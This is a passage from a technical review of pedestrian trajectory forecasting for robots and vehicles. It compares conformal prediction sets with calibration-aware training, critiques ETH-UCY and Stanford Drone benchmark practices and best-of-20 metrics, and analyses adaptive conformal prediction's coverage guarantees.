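Multi-variable conformal prediction, the method that Lützow and colleagues propose, fits the shape and the size on the same data and pays for the extra freedom in another way. An ellipse centred on the forecast has three adjustable numbers, while a disc has one. For 99 calibration cases and a 90 per cent target, the method works as follows:

1. Find the smallest ellipse that contains all 99 errors.
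2. Remove the errors that determine this ellipse, which are the ones it would shrink without. There are at most three, and if there are fewer, remove others to make up the number.
3. Fit the smallest ellipse to the remaining 96 errors, remove three more in the same way, and fit a final ellipse to the remaining 93.

Three rounds of three errors each make nine errors. A new case falls outside the final ellipse with probability at most 9 in 100, by a symmetry argument like the one for ranks. A fourth round would raise this bound to 12 in 100, above the permitted 10. A disc has one adjustable number, so the same procedure removes nine errors one at a time and stops at the 90th smallest, which is ordinary split conformal prediction.

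In general, a shape with q adjustable numbers and r rounds of fitting has a failure probability of at most qr/(n+1). The proof requires a convex fitting problem, in which any mixture of two acceptable shapes is also acceptable. Single ellipses and boxes meet this condition, but unions of ellipses do not. For unions, Lützow and colleagues penalise each error that falls outside the shape, then calculate the coverage of the result. The calculated coverage is guaranteed only if the engineer fixes the possible penalties beforehand. The version they tested adjusts the penalty as it runs, so it has no proven guarantee.

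The table gives average areas from 500 repetitions of the vehicle test, again for positions three seconds ahead. The target here was 95 per cent coverage, with a one-in-a-million chance that a calibrated system falls short.

| Use of the 2,000 calibration cases | One ellipse | Three ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters for the shape, a quarter for the size | 7.55 | 3.33 |
| Half for the shape, half for the size | 6.82 | 2.79 |
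| All for both | 5.64 | 2.76 |

With one ellipse, fitting everything together reduced the area by 17 per cent compared with an even split. With three ellipses, it reduced the area by only 1 per cent, and the sets no longer had a proof of validity. When Lützow and colleagues allowed a one-in-ten chance of falling short, the even split gave the smaller union, with an area of 2.21 against 2.34. This evidence therefore favours an even split for pedestrians who may take one of several paths. Using three ellipses instead of one reduced the area far more than any change in how the data were used.

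Whole paths are harder still, because a finite set needs at least q/δ − 1 calibration cases, where q is the number of adjustable numbers in the set's shape and δ is the allowed miss rate. At 90 per cent coverage, one radius for each of 12 steps requires 119 cases, the same as the union bound. A separate ellipse at each step requires 359, and a general ellipsoid in 24 dimensions, which has 300 adjustable numbers, requires 2,999. The coverage bound also becomes loose when few errors determine each fit. On supply-chain data with eight outputs, the method's ellipsoids covered 99.2 per cent of cases instead of the intended 95. With four or more outputs, an even split of the data gave smaller sets.

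### Training for calibration or calibrating afterwards

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object to conformal prediction on two grounds. It needs scarce pedestrian recordings that could otherwise be used for training. It also does not change the forecaster, so one that cannot distinguish predictable people from unpredictable ones still cannot after calibration. They prefer to train the forecaster to give reliable regions from the start.

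Their training method applies to forecasters that predict a Gaussian with centre μ and covariance matrix Σ for each position. For the true position x, it computes

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

the squared distance from the centre in units of the predicted spread. If the Gaussian is right, D² is at most c with a probability of 1 − e^(−c/2), whatever the size or shape of Σ. The training target adds two terms:

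- the average gap, over many values of c, between this probability and the share of pedestrians whose D² was at most c, multiplied by a weight between 1 and 4
- the average distance between the predicted centre and the true position

The observed share changes in jumps, which a network cannot learn from, so they replace it with a smoothed estimate.

The gap term pools all the pedestrians at a given time step, so spreads that are too small for some people can partly cancel spreads that are too large for others. Even if training succeeds completely, it provides calibration only on average, as a basic conformal set does.

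### Collisions in recorded crowds

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues ran their simulated robot in 16-second stretches of the recorded crowds. It planned 12 steps ahead and replanned as it moved, and the recorded people could not react to it. They trained each of four forecasters twice, once in the usual way and once with the new target. Two were recurrent networks, a plain one and Social-LSTM. The others, Social-STGCNN and DSTIGCN, represent people and their interactions as a graph. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, first for the usual training and then for the new one.

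| Scene and number of runs | Plain recurrent network | Social-LSTM | Social-STGCNN | DSTIGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 44 | 16 → 9 | 9 → 16 | 5 → 7 | 20 → 9 |
| HOTEL, 64 | 9 → 11 | 5 → 9 | 20 → 14 | 6 → 9 |
| ZARA, 108 | 18 → 11 | 16 → 12 | 22 → 20 | 15 → 15 |
| UNIV, 52 | 17 → 10 | 15 → 13 | 29 → 15 | 23 → 21 |

Collisions fell in ten of the sixteen comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Over the 1,072 runs with each kind of training, the collision rate fell from about 16 to 13 per cent. This modest improvement comes almost entirely from ZARA and UNIV.

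The most striking result is DSTIGCN in the ETH scene, where the new training raised the average forecast error from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet collisions fell from 20 to 9 per cent of runs, or from about nine runs to four. The ellipse meant to hold 99 per cent of true positions held only 62 per cent with the usual training and 95 per cent with the new training. With the new training, the robot also took twice as long to reach its goal, along a path 30 per cent longer. Less accurate forecasts with more realistic uncertainty were safer here, but part of the benefit came from the robot's slower, less direct movement.

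It is less clear that the calibrated ellipses themselves kept the robot away from people. The planner ruled out positions where it estimated the collision probability at more than 20 per cent. It calculated this estimate by multiplying the predicted density at the robot's position by the area of a circle with a radius of 0.4 metres. Once the predicted standard deviation exceeds about 0.63 metres in each direction, the estimate is below 20 per cent everywhere, so the rule excludes nothing. Forecasts with an average error of 3.25 metres would mostly exceed this threshold if their spreads were realistic. The robot still had to keep 0.8 metres from each predicted centre, and the planner penalised closeness to people, measured in predicted standard deviations. The detours in ETH probably came from this penalty.

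In HOTEL, calibration improved for all four forecasters, but collisions rose for three of them. Each increase was between one and three runs, so they could be chance. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues suggest that small improvements in calibration, such as those of Social-LSTM in ETH and DSTIGCN in HOTEL, are not enough to help the planner. This explanation doesn't fit the plain recurrent network in HOTEL very well, since its average calibration error fell by about a third and its collisions still rose slightly. Social-STGCNN in ETH differs because the new training made its calibration worse.

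The trained calibration also weakened on unseen scenes. When DSTIGCN was trained and tested on parts of the same scene, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies was 5.6 percentage points with the new training target and 10.9 with the usual one. When it was trained on three of the scenes and tested on the fourth, the average gaps rose to 15.2 and 19.6 points, respectively. In ZARA, the new target did worse than the usual one, with a gap of 14.4 points against 10.3.

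### Combining the two

These tests are evidence that calibration matters to a planner, but not that training achieves it better than conformal prediction, because none of them included a conformal set. An obvious comparison in the ETH scene would have been the original DSTIGCN with conformal ellipses, which would have kept the average error of 1.14 metres.

The objection about spare data is partly right for a scene as small as ETH, but a shortage of data also harms training. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues blame the large errors in ETH on overfitting. A network that looks calibrated on its training data may also be overconfident about new people, and engineers can't detect this without held-out recordings. An engineer who has to hold out some cases to check the calibration can use them to set the size of the regions instead, although a separate check of the finished system then needs a few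 more.

Conformal prediction does not improve the forecast, which is a good reason to combine it with training on the new target. An engineer can train the forecaster first and then use D² as the nonconformity score. Training then determines which pedestrians get the larger ellipses, and conformal prediction determines how large the ellipses must be overall. Only the conformal step guarantees coverage from a finite number of cases, and it does so even if the training went badly. It is also easier to repeat, since the engineer can update the threshold with recordings from another street without retraining the network.

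In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a vehicle forecaster predicts a covariance for each position, and a conformal step rescales it using held-out data. This removed most of the gap between measured coverage and the 95 per cent target in both versions of the forecaster.

The staircase tests in *ELLIPSE* show that training still matters. Calibrating the simpler model on data artificially varied to imitate new conditions greatly improved its coverage but made its sets much larger. The full method also used varied data in training, and its coverage slightly exceeded the target while its sets stayed reasonably compact.

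## Comparing forecasters on ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset

Better forecasts allow smaller prediction sets, so an engineer usually compares forecasters before calibrating one. Almost every new forecaster is published with error figures on two collections of recordings, ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset. These figures are an incomplete basis for comparison, because they usually give the error of only the best of 20 guesses and measure neither coverage nor the area a planner has to avoid.

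### The two datasets

ETH-UCY combines recordings from two research groups. Pellegrini and colleagues published the ETH and HOTEL scenes in 2009, and Lerner and colleagues published the recordings used for UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2 in 2007. Raised cameras filmed pedestrians at a university, outside a hotel and near shops, and the positions are in metres. Researchers train a forecaster on four scenes, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every scene. They then average the five errors with equal weight. Reducing the error by 5 centimetres in the small ETH scene alone therefore lowers the average by 1 centimetre, which is often the whole difference between two leading forecasters.

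Testing on an unseen scene is meant to measure how well a forecaster works in a new place. In their 2024 paper, Hetzel and colleagues doubt that it does, citing Schoeller's finding of correlations between the five scenes. Most paths in these scenes run horizontally or vertically, and a slightly modified constant-velocity forecast had errors comparable to those of neural networks.

The Stanford Drone Dataset shows a university campus from above. *The Stanford Drone Dataset is More Complex than We Think* (Andle, Soucy and colleagues, 2022) describes 60 videos from 8 locations, with positions in pixels at 30 frames a second. Researchers reduce these to the usual 2.5 positions a second. The counts for the 8 locations add up to 10,300 trajectories, a little over half from pedestrians and most of the rest from cyclists. Other papers give different figures for the dataset. *openDD* (2020) reports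 10,240 trajectories and nine hours of video, while *Trajectory Prediction with Latent Belief Energy-Based Model* (2021) reports more than 11,000 pedestrians in 20 scenes. An error in pixels has no fixed length in metres, because the image scale depends on the drone's height.

Researchers also divide the Stanford videos in different ways. Many follow TrajNet, a public benchmark that uses different scenes for training and testing. Others, including *MSN* (2021), train on 36 videos, tune on 12 and test on 12. Some papers test on all road users and others mainly on pedestrians, as *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) points out. For its comparison, *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) retrained the forecasters that had used a different split.

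### Faults that change the scores

Many Stanford trajectories include positions recorded while the person was outside the picture. These are labelled "lost" but still have coordinates, which either stay at the edge of the picture or move back into it in a straight line. About 72 per cent of the trajectories begin with lost positions. Training on them teaches a forecaster that people often stand still. Andle and colleagues trained two neural forecasters, PECNet and Y-net, with and without the lost positions, then tested them on pedestrians in inD, a drone dataset of German intersections. Removing the lost positions lowered the average error from 7.8 to 7.2 pixels for PECNet and from 8.8 to 7.5 pixels for Y-net.

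The identity labels are also unreliable. In one video, the same person has four trajectories with different identity numbers. Some videos were recorded at the same time and show overlapping areas, so a random split can put one person in both the training and the test data. TrajNet mostly avoids this.

*MGF* (2024), which presents a flow model, lists similar problems in ETH-UCY. The ETH scene has two versions in use, with 5,492 and 8,908 frames, and the same forecaster tends to score better on the longer one. Yet results from both appear side by side. A table in *AGMA* (2026) lists errors in the ETH scene of 0.27 metres for the SocialCircle forecaster and 0.39 metres for MGF, but SocialCircle used the longer version and MGF the shorter one.

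A programming error had a larger effect. An early version of Trajectron++ gave the network information about the future it had to predict, and other forecasters reused the code. *MGF* corrects for this and reports an average error of 0.31 metres for the diffusion model MID on ETH-UCY. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) still lists MID at 0.21 metres, apparently the score from before the correction.

### One guess and the best of twenty

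For a single predicted path, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/12) Σₜ |ŷₜ − yₜ|

FDE = |ŷ₁₂ − y₁₂|

When a forecaster gives K paths, papers usually report the smallest error among them:

minADE = min over k of (1/12) Σₜ |ŷₖ,ₜ − yₜ|

minFDE = min over k of |ŷₖ,₁₂ − y₁₂|

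Researchers then average these numbers over all test cases. Suppose a woman walks into the road, and a forecaster predicts three paths over three time steps. The table shows the errors in metres.

| Predicted path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Diagonally across | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Along the pavement | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

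The best-of-three errors are 0.5 and 0.5 metres, although no single path achieves both. If the forecaster rates the pavement path as the most likely, the errors for a planner that relies on it are 2 and 3 metres. *Social Graph Mamba* (2026) calls choosing the best path "oracle selection", which is accurate because the choice requires already knowing the future.

More guesses reduce this error even when they add no information about where the person will go. Suppose a person is equally likely to end up anywhere within 3 metres of a point. A single guess at the centre is off by 2 metres on average, while the nearest of 20 guesses spread evenly over the disc is off by only about half a metre. A best-of-20 score is therefore not comparable with a single-path score.

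Real forecasters show the same gap. In the ETH scene, the best of 20 paths from *TIGFlow-GRPO* ended 0.55 metres from the true position on average, while the average path ended 2.72 metres away. The best-of-20 score also barely changed when the other paths improved. A final stage of training, which rewarded paths for keeping clear of other people and obstacles, lowered the average final error from 2.86 to 2.72 metres but changed the best-of-20 final error by only 2 millimetres.

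Some forecasters draw more paths than they return. *MGF* draws 500 paths, sorts them into 20 clusters and returns one path for each. In a simple version of the model, clustering cut the best-of-20 final error from 0.61 to 0.54 metres on ETH-UCY and from 21.3 to 18.8 pixels on the Stanford data. However, the share of returned paths that enter the road no longer estimates the probability of crossing. If 25 of the 500 paths (5%) enter the road, they may fill several of the 20 clusters.

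### Straight lines against neural networks

Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) built *MultiPath*, a network that starts from a fixed list of typical paths, assigns each a probability and adjusts the paths to the scene. For the Stanford data, the list had 64 straight paths in 16 directions and one for standing still. They compared the network with a straight line fitted to the observed positions, a network that predicts one Gaussian path, and a variational autoencoder. The table gives the errors of all four methods in pixels.

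| Forecaster | ADE of one path | FDE of one path | Best-of-five ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26.1 | 53.2 | – |
| One-path network | 26.7 | 54.3 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 30.9 | 61.4 | 26.3 |
| MultiPath | 28.3 | 58.4 | 17.5 |

On the Stanford data, MultiPath's most likely path was less accurate than the straight line. The straight line probably did well because people crossing a campus mostly keep moving in the same direction. One of MultiPath's five most likely paths was much closer to the truth, which helps a planner that can prepare for all five but not one that follows the top-ranked path. On the team's own driving data, in which they had limited the share of cars that were parked or going straight, MultiPath's single path was off by about 1.2 metres and the straight line by 3.3.

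*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad) reports an average error of 0.52 metres and a final error of 1.14 metres for a constant-velocity forecast on ETH-UCY. Current networks have errors about a third as large or less when scored on the best of 20 paths, but networks that predict one path have errors much closer to those of the constant-velocity forecast. In *Encore* (2026), a plain transformer that draws no random samples has average and final errors of 0.55 and 1.04 metres, averaged over the five scenes, and the best variant without sampling has errors of 0.43 and 0.91. The full model, which samples 20 paths and accounts for interactions between people, has errors of 0.17 and 0.28.

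Mixing the two kinds of score can also make a new forecaster look worse than it is. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports single-path errors of 0.29 and 0.51 metres on ETH-UCY. Its table compares these with errors of 0.44 and 0.75 metres for Social-STGCNN, the same as that forecaster's best-of-20 errors in *MGF*. If the new errors do come from one path per person, the improvement over earlier single-path forecasters is much larger than the table suggests.

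### Current scores

The table lists best-of-20 scores from four papers of 2026, with the average error first and the final error second.

| Forecaster | ETH-UCY (metres) | Stanford (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Encore | 0.17 / 0.28 | 6.11 / 9.84 |
| AGMA | 0.18 / 0.29 | 7.23 / 10.92 |
| DD-MDN | 0.19 / 0.31 | 7.19 / 11.82 |
| TIGFlow-GRPO | 0.20 / 0.31 | 7.37 / 11.67 |

The strongest forecasters of 2025 perform almost the same as these. *Encore* reports errors for Reverberation, the forecaster it builds on, of 0.17 and 0.28 metres on ETH-UCY and 6.14 and 9.87 pixels on the Stanford data.

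Encore's lead on the Stanford data is probably partly due to its split of 36, 12 and 12 videos. Encore's comparison table includes both SocialCircle, at 6.54 pixels, and Y-net, at 7.85, although *MGF* lists them under different splits. The caption in *AGMA* gives the Stanford errors in metres, but they must be in pixels, because an average error of 7.23 metres would exceed the 6 metres that a person walks in 4.8 seconds.

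The other differences are too small to rank the forecasters, because even a single forecaster's score varies between papers. MoFlow, a flow model from 2025, has an average Stanford error of 7.50, 7.63 or 7.66 pixels depending on the paper, while AGMA and DD-MDN differ by only 0.04 pixels. On ETH-UCY, DD-MDN scores 0.19 metres in its own paper and 0.20 in *TIGFlow-GRPO*. Hetzel and colleagues say that progress on ETH-UCY has levelled off since 2023, and *Encore* mentions errors in the recorded positions of the ETH and HOTEL scenes as one limit.

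Averages also hide a few very bad forecasts. The flow model FlowChain has an average best-of-20 error of 0.29 metres in the UNIV scene, but its ten worst cases average 3.13 metres. *MGF* reduced the worst-case average to 0.75 metres by adding training paths rotated to imitate sharp turns and U-turns. Such turns are rare enough that they hardly affect the benchmark score, but a car's planner still needs to account for them.

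### Errors for several people at once

The usual scores are computed from the best predicted path for each person separately. Suppose two people walk towards each other and both step to their right. The forecaster predicts two joint futures. In the first, only the left-hand walker steps to the right, and in the second only the right-hand walker does, so the two collide in both. The best-of-two error is still zero, because each person's true path appears in one of the futures.

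A joint error requires one future to fit everyone:

joint minADE = min over k of the average, over all people in the scene, of their ADE in future k

If stepping to the wrong side gives an error of 1 metre, the joint error is 0.5 metres, because each predicted future puts one of the two people on the wrong side. A planner that looks for a gap between two people needs this stricter measure, since the gap depends on where both of them go.

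Joint forecasts can also be tested by counting collisions, where predicted people come too close to each other. On the Stanford data, 12.3 per cent of *TIGFlow-GRPO*'s predictions over 4.8 seconds had a collision, compared with 19.7 per cent for MoFlow. The usual score, average best-of-20 error, was only 3 per cent lower, so it reflects little of this change. Fewer collisions were expected because the model's training rewarded keeping a distance.

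### Scores for the whole forecast

Suppose 80 per cent of people stay on the pavement and 20 per cent cross, and the two end points are 4 metres apart. The table compares three samplers that each draw 20 paths. The energy score is the mean distance from the samples to the truth, minus half the mean distance between two samples. All values are in metres, and lower is better.

| Share of samples that cross | Best-of-20 error | Average error | Energy score |
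|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.01 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Best-of-20 error is slightly lower for the sampler that greatly overstates the probability of crossing than for the correct sampler. This error is smallest when 48 per cent of the samples cross. The average error is lowest for the sampler that never predicts a crossing. Only the energy score ranks the correct sampler first. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that no other forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

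Zabolotnii and colleagues cite a similar result for continuous distributions, in which minimising best-of-K error pushes a forecaster towards the square root of the true density and so makes rare futures look too likely. *MGF*, by contrast, argues that best-of-20 scoring makes forecasts too narrow. A forecaster can have both faults, since it may predict too many crossings and still underestimate how far people stray from each predicted path.

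Log-likelihood, the logarithm of the predicted density at the true position, is also a proper score. On the Stanford data, Chai and colleagues found a log-likelihood of 3.52 per coordinate for MultiPath and 3.06 for the one-path network, so MultiPath assigned the true position about 1.6 times the density in each coordinate. MultiPath was the better forecaster by this measure, although its top-ranked path was worse. Log-likelihood requires a density, which many samplers do not provide, and a good value does not prove that a 90 per cent region contains 90 per cent of people.

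*Probabilistic Symmetry for Improved Trajectory Forecasting* proposes a score for the region itself. If the person is inside the region, the score is its area, A. If she is outside, the region is enlarged along the forecaster's density contours until it reaches her, and the score is A + (B − A)/δ, where B is the enlarged area. With δ at 0.1, a region of 5 square metres scores 5 if it contains her and 25 if it must grow to 7 square metres to reach her.

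With this penalty, the average score is best when the share of people outside their regions is exactly δ. Enlarging every region by a small area adds that area to every score but subtracts 1/δ times that area for each person still outside, so the two effects cancel at that share. The score combines coverage and area in one number, and an engineer can also use it for conformal sets that grow in a fixed way.

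A reliability curve shows coverage at every level instead of just one. Hetzel and colleagues (2024) build it from the share of forecast samples that have a higher density than the true position, which HPD-split also uses as its score. If this share is 70 per cent, the true position lies on the edge of the 70 per cent region. The curve compares each stated level with the proportion of people whose true positions fall inside the region for that level.

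Hetzel and colleagues also measure sharpness, the size of the 68 and 95 per cent regions, because a forecaster can be perfectly reliable while predicting the same broad distribution for every pedestrian.

### Accuracy and calibration in DD-MDN

DD-MDN, which Hetzel and colleagues developed for the 2026 robotics conference ICRA, aims for accurate paths and reliable probabilities from one network. It works as follows:

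1. Encode the person's past positions, the movements of people nearby and a map of walkable ground within 10 metres.
2. Start from random noise and, in a few diffusion steps, turn it into the centres and spreads of several Gaussians for each future time step.
3. Combine these Gaussians in two ways. One set of weights gives a separate mixture at each step, for the regions. The other links Gaussians across steps into whole paths with probabilities.
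4. Train both mixtures to give the true positions a high density, with 20 times as much weight on the separate steps as on the whole paths.
5. Drop unlikely paths and share out the 20 guesses among the rest according to their probabilities, adding typical deviations that the network has learned.

The heavy weight on separate steps preserves the regions' calibration, while the small weight on whole paths is enough to join the steps into plausible movements. Each predicted path also gets a confidence score based on the forecast's density along it.

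DD-MDN is almost as accurate with two past positions as with eight. On ETH-UCY, its average and final errors were 0.19 and 0.31 metres with eight positions, and 0.20 and 0.32 with two. SingularTrajectory, the best earlier method for such short observations, had errors of 0.25 and 0.40. On the Stanford data, DD-MDN's final error rose from 11.8 pixels with eight positions to 12.4 with two. On inD, with all eight positions, its errors were 0.20 and 0.36 metres, compared with 0.37 and 0.59 for the best competing method.

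The table compares average reliability scores, for which 100 per cent is perfect.

| Dataset | Accuracy-focused forecasters | DD-MDN |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | LED 84.4%, SingularTrajectory 85.9% | 91.8% |
| Stanford | MID 83.4%, MoFlow 87.6% | 94.3% |
| inD | AgentFormer 85.8%, Di-Long 89.2% | 98.3% |

DD-MDN's rivals tended to be overconfident, predicting regions that were too small. On the Stanford data, the largest gap between stated and observed frequencies was about 15 percentage points for DD-MDN, 22 for MoFlow and 27 for MID. DD-MDN is clearly better, but 15 points is still a large gap for a planner that assumes a 90 per cent region will contain the pedestrian 90 per cent of the time. Only the inD result meets the 95 per cent target that Hetzel and colleagues asked for in 2024.

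The comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the other forecasters provide no density, so the researchers estimated one by smoothing 10,000 samples, and the smoothing may affect reliability. The comparison also omits the size of the regions. Hetzel and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts can be too broad in crowds, where a robot has the least room.

In a separate test on larger versions of three datasets, the diffusion stage raised average reliability by 0.4 to 3.5 points compared with a simple linear layer. So most of the good calibration seems to come from the mixtures and the training target.

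### Forecasters inside a driving system

Pedestrian positions in benchmarks have been cleaned up by hand, whereas a car has to rely on its own sensors. Zabolotnii and colleagues added four neural forecasters to Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, and replayed 18 recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia, totaling 4 hours and 15 minutes. The system detected and tracked pedestrians from laser scans, and the forecasters made new predictions every 0.4 seconds on a laptop. Because the drives were replayed, the pedestrians could not react to the system's plans.

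They computed the error at every update, averaged it for each person and then averaged over people, so someone who stays in view for a long time counts no more than someone who passes quickly. The table gives the average error in metres for the best of one, five or ten paths.

| Forecaster | One path | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
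| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | – |

All four networks did worse than constant velocity when each predicted one path, but the three that were tested with ten paths did better. The difference is clearest for GATraj, whose best-of-20 error on ETH-UCY is 0.17 metres, a third of the constant-velocity error, but whose most likely path in Tartu was 17 per cent worse than constant velocity.

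The test put the networks at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ETH-UCY or the Stanford data, and the raw recordings were too noisy to retrain them. PECNet and SGNet give no probabilities, so their single path was chosen at random from their output. Networks trained on data from the same sensors might also beat constant velocity when limited to one path. But in this test, an engineer who had picked GATraj for its benchmark score and used only its top-ranked path would have got better predictions from constant velocity.

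### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison first requires that every forecaster get the same number of guesses, counting any extra samples drawn before clustering. It should also report the error of the top-ranked path next to the best-of-K error, and include a constant-velocity baseline tested on exactly the same cases.

Coverage and area are easy to add. minFDE averages the distance from the true final position to the nearest of K guesses over all test cases, and PCP uses the same distance as its nonconformity score for that step. A researcher who has computed minFDE already has the scores needed for a conformal set, and only has to set aside some people for calibration, take the 90 per cent rank instead of the mean, and measure the area of the union of discs.

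Measuring the area of prediction sets shows whether a forecaster's guesses are merely spread out. In the example of a person who may end up anywhere within 3 metres of a point, making 20 guesses instead of one cuts the error of the closest guess from 2 metres to about half a metre. But any set with 90 per cent coverage must still fill 90 per cent of the disc, about 25 square metres, even if it is split into 20 pieces. A forecaster that can predict where people are likely to go would need less area.

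A paper should list the area of the prediction sets at each time step, with all forecasters compared at the same coverage. None of the four 2026 papers in the table of current scores reports conformal sets on the Stanford data. For forecasts of several people, a paper should report a joint error or the coverage of everyone in the scene alongside the individual figures.

The split has to keep all of one person's windows on the same side, and Stanford videos that show the same ground at the same time should stay together. Testing on an unseen scene measures a different kind of generalization from testing on new people in a familiar scene, so a paper should report both results. It should also state which version of the ETH scene it used, which Stanford road users it included and how it handled lost positions.

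## When pedestrians behave differently from the calibration data

The rank argument holds only if the new pedestrian is exchangeable with the people in the calibration data. This condition can fail for two reasons, which need different remedies.

One cause is a new place or a new crowd. An engineer might calibrate a delivery robot on students crossing a campus, then send it past a primary school. Children run and turn more suddenly, so their scores are higher and coverage falls below 90 per cent. If the children ignore the robot, the engineer can fix this simply, though slowly, by recording people at the school and calibrating again. The new discs are valid for as long as the crowd stays the same.

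People also react to the vehicle. Take the earlier example in which 20 per cent of people cross, and the smallest 90 per cent set contains 94 per cent of those who stay but only 75 per cent of those who cross. Suppose the calibration recordings came from cars that kept their speed. A planner that has to avoid the disc in the road slows down, and some people who would have waited now step out. If the share who cross rises to 60 per cent, coverage drops from 90 to 83 per cent, even though the forecaster predicts each path as well as before.

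Recalibrating does not solve the problem, because the new recordings contain more people who cross. The disc in the road therefore grows, the car slows down earlier, and still more people cross, which invalidates the new sets. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this circular dependence a "logical deadlock" in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*.

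### Adjusting the disc after every miss

Adaptive conformal prediction, which CAFHT uses as its first stage, drops the assumption of exchangeability altogether. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, built a planner around it. They replace the fixed failure probability δ in the rank formula with a number δ(t) that changes after every observation:

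δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t))

Here e(t) is 1 if the person was outside her disc at time t and 0 if she was inside, and γ is a learning rate that the engineer chooses. The rank formula then uses δ(t+1) to pick the next radius from the prediction errors observed so far during the run, so the method needs no separate calibration data.

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each hit raises δ(t) by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by 0.045. Three misses in a row lower δ(t) from 0.1 to −0.035. The rule makes the radius infinite whenever δ(t) is at or below zero, and here it would stay infinite for eight steps, or 3.2 seconds. Dixit and colleagues use the largest physically possible error instead of an infinite radius.

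The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T steps, everything cancels except the first and last values of δ(t):

(share of misses) − δ = (δ(0) − δ(T)) / (γT)

δ(t), including its last value, stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When δ(t) is below 0, the disc cannot miss, so δ(t) rises, and when it is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so δ(t) falls. With γ = 0.05, 1,000 steps and a starting value of 0.1, the share of misses is at most 0.15/50 = 0.3 percentage points above the target and at most 0.95/50 = 1.9 points below it, so between 8.1 and 10.3 per cent of the discs miss, whatever the pedestrians do.

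At 0.4 seconds each, 1,000 steps take almost seven minutes. For an encounter of 10 seconds, or 25 steps, the same formula allows a miss rate up to 12 percentage points above the target. A small learning rate weakens the bound further. With γ = 0.0008, the lowest rate that Dixit and colleagues use, the miss rate can be almost 13 points above the target even after 1,000 steps. A large rate strengthens the bound but makes the radius jump. Dixit and colleagues run several rates in parallel and give more weight to those that have recently worked well. They also keep δ(t) between 0 and 1, which discards part of the correction whenever a miss would push δ(t) below zero, so the bound is no longer strictly guaranteed.

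Forecasts of several steps raise another difficulty, because nobody can measure the error of a 12-step forecast until 4.8 seconds later. Dixit and colleagues keep a separate δ(t) for each step of the horizon and compare the person's present position with the forecast made that many steps ago. The disc for 4.8 seconds ahead therefore depends on forecasts that are at least 4.8 seconds old. If a pedestrian has just begun to react to the car, none of the 12-step forecasts made since then can be scored for 4.8 seconds. Their proof covers only the one-step disc, which is 0.4 seconds ahead on the standard benchmarks.

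### When every miss falls in the dangerous seconds

An average over time does not show when the misses happen. Suppose a robot drives past people who walk straight for 18 steps at a time, and then someone turns in front of it for two. The one-step forecast is off by 10 centimetres while people walk straight and by 60 centimetres during the turn.

If δ(t) starts again at 0.1 with γ at 0.05, the 18 quiet steps are all hits and raise δ(t) to 0.19. When the person turns, the radius is therefore only the 81st percentile of past errors. At most a tenth of those errors came from turns, so the radius is 10 centimetres and the disc misses her. The miss lowers δ(t) to 0.145, which still gives a radius of 10 centimetres, and the disc misses her again. The second miss returns δ(t) to 0.1, and the cycle repeats.

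The discs cover 18 of every 20 steps, exactly 90 per cent, so the theorem holds, but they cover none of the steps in the 0.8 seconds when someone is in front of the robot. The rule makes the problem slightly worse than a fixed δ would suggest, because the quiet steps lower the percentile just before each turn. A higher learning rate would make the rule react faster after the first miss, but that miss already occurs during the dangerous 0.8 seconds.

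Dixit and colleagues tested their planner in simulation on a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two failure probabilities, δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.05. The drone planned half a second ahead, 20 times a second. In runs where the planner found a path, the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2 per cent of the time at δ = 0.025 and every time at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.025, its average closest distance to the frisbee was about half of that with a Gaussian estimate of the uncertainty, and a fifth of that with an estimate from resampled data.

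However, the planner found a path in only 84 and 81 per cent of runs, compared with 97 and 98 per cent for the Gaussian estimate. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in the size of the sets when the learning rate is too large. If a run without a path counts as a failure, the Gaussian estimate did better. The frisbee also could not react to the drone, so the experiment tests adaptation to poor forecasts but not what happens when plan and behaviour affect each other.

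*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2024) applies a similar idea to recorded vehicles from Argoverse. It adds a module to an existing forecaster to estimate the spread of each prediction, then multiplies this spread by a number q. After every prediction, q goes up if the average miss rate so far is above 10 per cent and down if it is below. The table gives measured coverage for a target of 90 per cent.

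| Forecaster | Estimated spread only | With the adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60% | 83% |
| LaneGCN | 50% | 75% |
| LBA | 57% | 72% |
| LBF | 57% | 72% |

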